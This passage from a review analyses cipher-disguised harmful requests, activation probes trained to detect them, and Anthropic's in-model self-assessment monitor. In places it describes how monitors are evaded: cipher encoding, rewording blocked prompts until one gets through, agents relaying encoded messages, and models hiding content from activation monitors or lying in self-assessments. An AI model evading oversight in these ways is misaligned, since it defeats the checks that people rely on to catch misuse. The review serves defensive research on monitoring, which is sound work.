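The three held-out ciphers also share features with ciphers in the training data. The new scrambled alphabet differs from two in the training data only in which letter stands for which, and the new verse cipher is a close variant of the old one. Only the grid code belongs to what the researchers count as a new family, and it too replaces characters one at a time. Success on these ciphers shows that the probe did not simply memorise particular strings, but it doesn't show how the probe would handle a very different disguise.

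Youstra and colleagues then varied the number of cipher families in the training data. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success with new ciphers. Adding one family improved the probe's performance dramatically, and each further family brought a smaller gain. The paper shows these results in a graph but doesn't give the values in its text. The researchers conclude that the probe learned a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the encoding.

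The two-number example suggests another explanation: the probe may be learning a shortcut, that ciphers mean harm. It could first learn this from the first family of harmful ciphers, and that family alone might teach it most of the rule, which would also produce a large gain followed by smaller ones. A comparison using harmless text in the held-out ciphers would distinguish the explanations, because false alarms would jump only if the probe had learned the shortcut.

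Youstra and colleagues also looked for other signs of harm in the activations. They trained a probe, removed the direction it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so probes separated the two groups almost perfectly, and performance stayed above chance until about the 300th. They infer that the model represents harm in many directions at once, so a single probe could miss some of it. That may be right, but the groups also differed in cipher, subject and fine-tuning, and those differences would also make them separable in many ways.

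They also tested whether shifting the model's activations along these directions changed its behaviour. Large shifts could make the model comply with a harmful request in plain English that it otherwise refused. In the published samples for the first direction, however, large shifts both forwards and backwards had this effect. If the direction simply ran from harmless to harmful, opposite shifts should have had opposite effects. The large shifts might instead have disturbed the model enough to stop it refusing, and the paper reports no random shifts for comparison.

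### The same cipher before and after the model can read it

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to detect misuse of biology from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They then put the users' messages into five ciphers, some of which replaced characters while others rearranged them. For each cipher, they tested the probes, without retraining them, on the original model and on a copy fine-tuned to read the cipher. They fine-tuned the copy on enciphered everyday conversations and worked examples of decoding.

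The table gives AUROC for the paper's main probe, which scored 99.9% on plain text.

| Cipher | Before the model learned it | After |
|---|---|---|
| Character numbers | 61.3% | 98.0% |
| Letters reordered by a number sequence | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Grid code | 61.5% | 97.1% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 64.2% | 98.9% |
| Scrambled alphabet | 61.5% | 98.7% |

Three other probes showed the same change, from 57–67% before fine-tuning to 96–99% after. The scores before fine-tuning are slightly above chance, which a probe can achieve without decoding anything. In the study of guard models and encodings by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 65.4%, and He and colleagues don't describe a control for length.

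The cipher shortcut can't easily explain these results. The paper doesn't state outright that the harmless conversations were also in cipher, but the low scores before fine-tuning suggest that they were. If only the harmful ones had been, the probes could have told them apart by the cipher alone. The probes also weren't trained on these ciphers. Once the model could decode the text, its activations evidently became similar enough to those for plain text that the probes' original weights worked again.

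The probes may have detected the subject of a conversation more than its purpose. The near-perfect score on plain text suggests that the researchers used the easier of their two biology tests, in which the harmful examples are attacks and the harmless ones are ordinary conversations on many subjects. A probe could score well on that test just by detecting that an enciphered message is about dangerous biology. The results don't show whether it could distinguish a harmful enciphered question from a harmless one in the same field.

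### Alarming words in harmless text

The same paper shows why that distinction matters. Its main purpose is to stop probes from reacting to single words, a problem the researchers found in earlier designs, including the probe that Cunningham and colleagues use in their classifier cascade. The earlier training method gives most weight to the highest-scoring passage. The new one takes the $K$ highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens and averages them:

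$$z_{\text{conversation}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar{z}_t$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the average score in the window ending at token $t$. With $K = 8$, one window that scores 8 among seven that score 0 gives a total of only 1, while eight windows that each score 3 give a total of 3. Training also penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations, which discourages isolated spikes.

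On the biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, these changes raised AUROC from 65% to 82% when it was computed only over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Ordinary AUROC, which was already above 97%, rose by less than one percentage point. It therefore doesn't show most of a difference that matters a great deal to a public service, and the cipher results use ordinary AUROC.

He and colleagues also wrote 448 innocent prompts that each contain an alarming biological term, in contexts such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. All the probes did worse on these, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a text classifier, so the problem isn't limited to probes. The new probe didn't flag a novelist's question about names for an invented disease. But most of the probes, including the new one, flagged requests for advice on a video game in which the player spreads a virus. The model's internal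 state presumably encoded that the requests were about a game, but the probes still reacted to the subject.

### Does training on plain text carry over?

The two studies seem to disagree. Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text did poorly on new ciphers, while He and colleagues' probes worked on five ciphers absent from their training data.

The studies' different metrics may explain part of the difference. Youstra and colleagues report the share of harmful prompts that score above a fixed cut-off. He and colleagues report AUROC, which can stay high even if a cipher lowers every score below the cut-off. They don't report recall on the ciphers at a fixed cut-off, so both results could hold for similar probes.

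The biology probes were also trained on attacks that disguise harmful content in other ways, as well as on plain text. They used every layer and many tokens, whereas the other probe used one layer and the last token. The copies in the first study had learned to give harmful answers in cipher, while those in the second had learned from everyday conversations. Training a model to comply could change how it represents harmful requests, which would make a probe built for the original model less reliable. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

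Languages offer a simpler comparison because the model can already read many of them. He and colleagues trained one version of their probe on English only and another on the same number of examples in several languages. On conversations in languages other than English, the English-only probe had an AUROC of 99.66% and the multilingual one 99.74%. This test also seems to have been easy, but the probe clearly did not depend on English words.

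### Meaning depends on who can decode it

The same encoded text produced almost no detectable sign of harm inside the original Llama model but a strong one inside its fine-tuned copy. Encoded text carries harmful meaning only for a reader who can decode it.

A probe's failure on a cipher may not matter much if the watched model can't use the cipher either. Youstra and colleagues dropped two stronger ciphers from their benchmark because the model never learned to write harmful answers in them. A separate guard model may fail to understand a cipher that the chat model can use, so the chat model's activations are the ones worth reading.

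Recognising harmful content may also take less skill than helping with it. Youstra and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B reasoned too poorly in cipher for the attack to work well, but probes on a fine-tuned version of the same model detected enciphered harm with an AUROC of at least 96%. The two teams trained the model differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds more widely, a probe would start to work before the model became dangerous in a new cipher.

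But the model isn't always the final reader. An AI agent might copy an encoded message into an email without understanding it, and the recipient might decode it. A program that the agent runs could also decode it. In either case, the agent's activations wouldn't represent the meaning unless the decoded text came back to the agent. So a probe on the agent can't replace a check on what the agent sends out.

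Probes are more promising for code words defined earlier in a conversation, such as "the audit" for a surprise party. The model has to use the definition to write a sensible reply, so its activations should reflect it, but neither study tests this.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

A developer can also use the model's internal state by asking the model a question. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, software adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. The server still holds the intermediate results from processing the conversation, so Claude doesn't have to process it again. An earlier Anthropic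 study of monitors that need little compute included a simpler version, which just added a classification prompt to the watched model.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the assessment adds less than 2% to the computing cost. Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct assessments.

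Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out any harm that both missed. When harm is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, the system would flag about 780 of them along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic uses the results to find accounts for review, and Ifeng reports that the company groups the flags by organisation every night. Grouping makes repeated misuse stand out, so a single mistaken flag is unlikely to have consequences for a user.

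The headline figures don't separate disguised conversations from plain ones, and Ifeng mentions no test of disguised content alone. In the closest result it describes, Anthropic left cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, and recall on those subjects hardly fell. For fraud, it stayed between 80% and over 90%. That suggests Claude was using a general understanding of harm, but fraud in plain English doesn't test whether that understanding extends to disguised text.

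Recall at the same false-positive rate rose with model size, from about 16% to 96% across four sizes, according to Ifeng. The article doesn't explain why the top figure exceeds Fable 5's 78%, and the two may come from different tests. The increase with size fits the idea that a monitor built into the model improves with the model's understanding. But larger models may simply be better at following the safety policy, so the increase doesn't show that they are better at detecting disguised content.

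### When the model misjudges itself

Ifeng reports that using self-assessment to block attacks reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a message blocked can keep rewording it until a version gets through. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment out of the user's sight. The 78% figure involves no attacker responding to the verdicts, so it is a poor guide to how well self-assessment would block attacks.

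Andrew O'Shei's short blog post *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (2026) raises a more basic worry, that a prompt which persuaded the model to cooperate might also influence its review. The post doesn't test this, and earlier results are mixed. Mariaccia and colleagues found that chat models often answer requests they can recognise as harmful, so asking the model afterwards whether a request was harmful can catch some that it answered. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found that models judge their own actions more leniently in the conversation where they took them, which is where self-assessment happens. Anthropic's special training may reduce that leniency, and much of the assessment concerns what the user asked for, not what Claude did.

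The training also has limits. Ifeng notes that Claude may inherit the blind spots of the model it learned from, and that a future model able to deceive people in its answers could also lie in its assessments. That makes self-assessment much less suitable for AI control than for catching misuse by customers.

A probe doesn't rely on the model's own reports. It is trained on labels that come from outside the model, so it can flag a conversation that the model would label harmless. This protection isn't complete, because training can change a model's activations as well as its reports. He and colleagues cite research in which models learned to hide content from activation monitors they had not encountered before. Neither cipher study tested attackers who were trying to evade the probe, which is a serious omission for a fine-tuning service, where the attacker chooses some of the training data.

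Probes also require access that many operators don't have. The company that runs a model can read its activations, as can anyone who runs an open model themselves. A business that uses a closed model over the internet usually receives only text, so it has to rely on the provider's probe or use a monitor that reads the text. Each new model needs its own probe, because the same position in the activations can mean something different in another model. The results on fine-tuned copies suggest that a provider may not need to retrain the probe for every customer, but it would have to check that the old cut-off still works.
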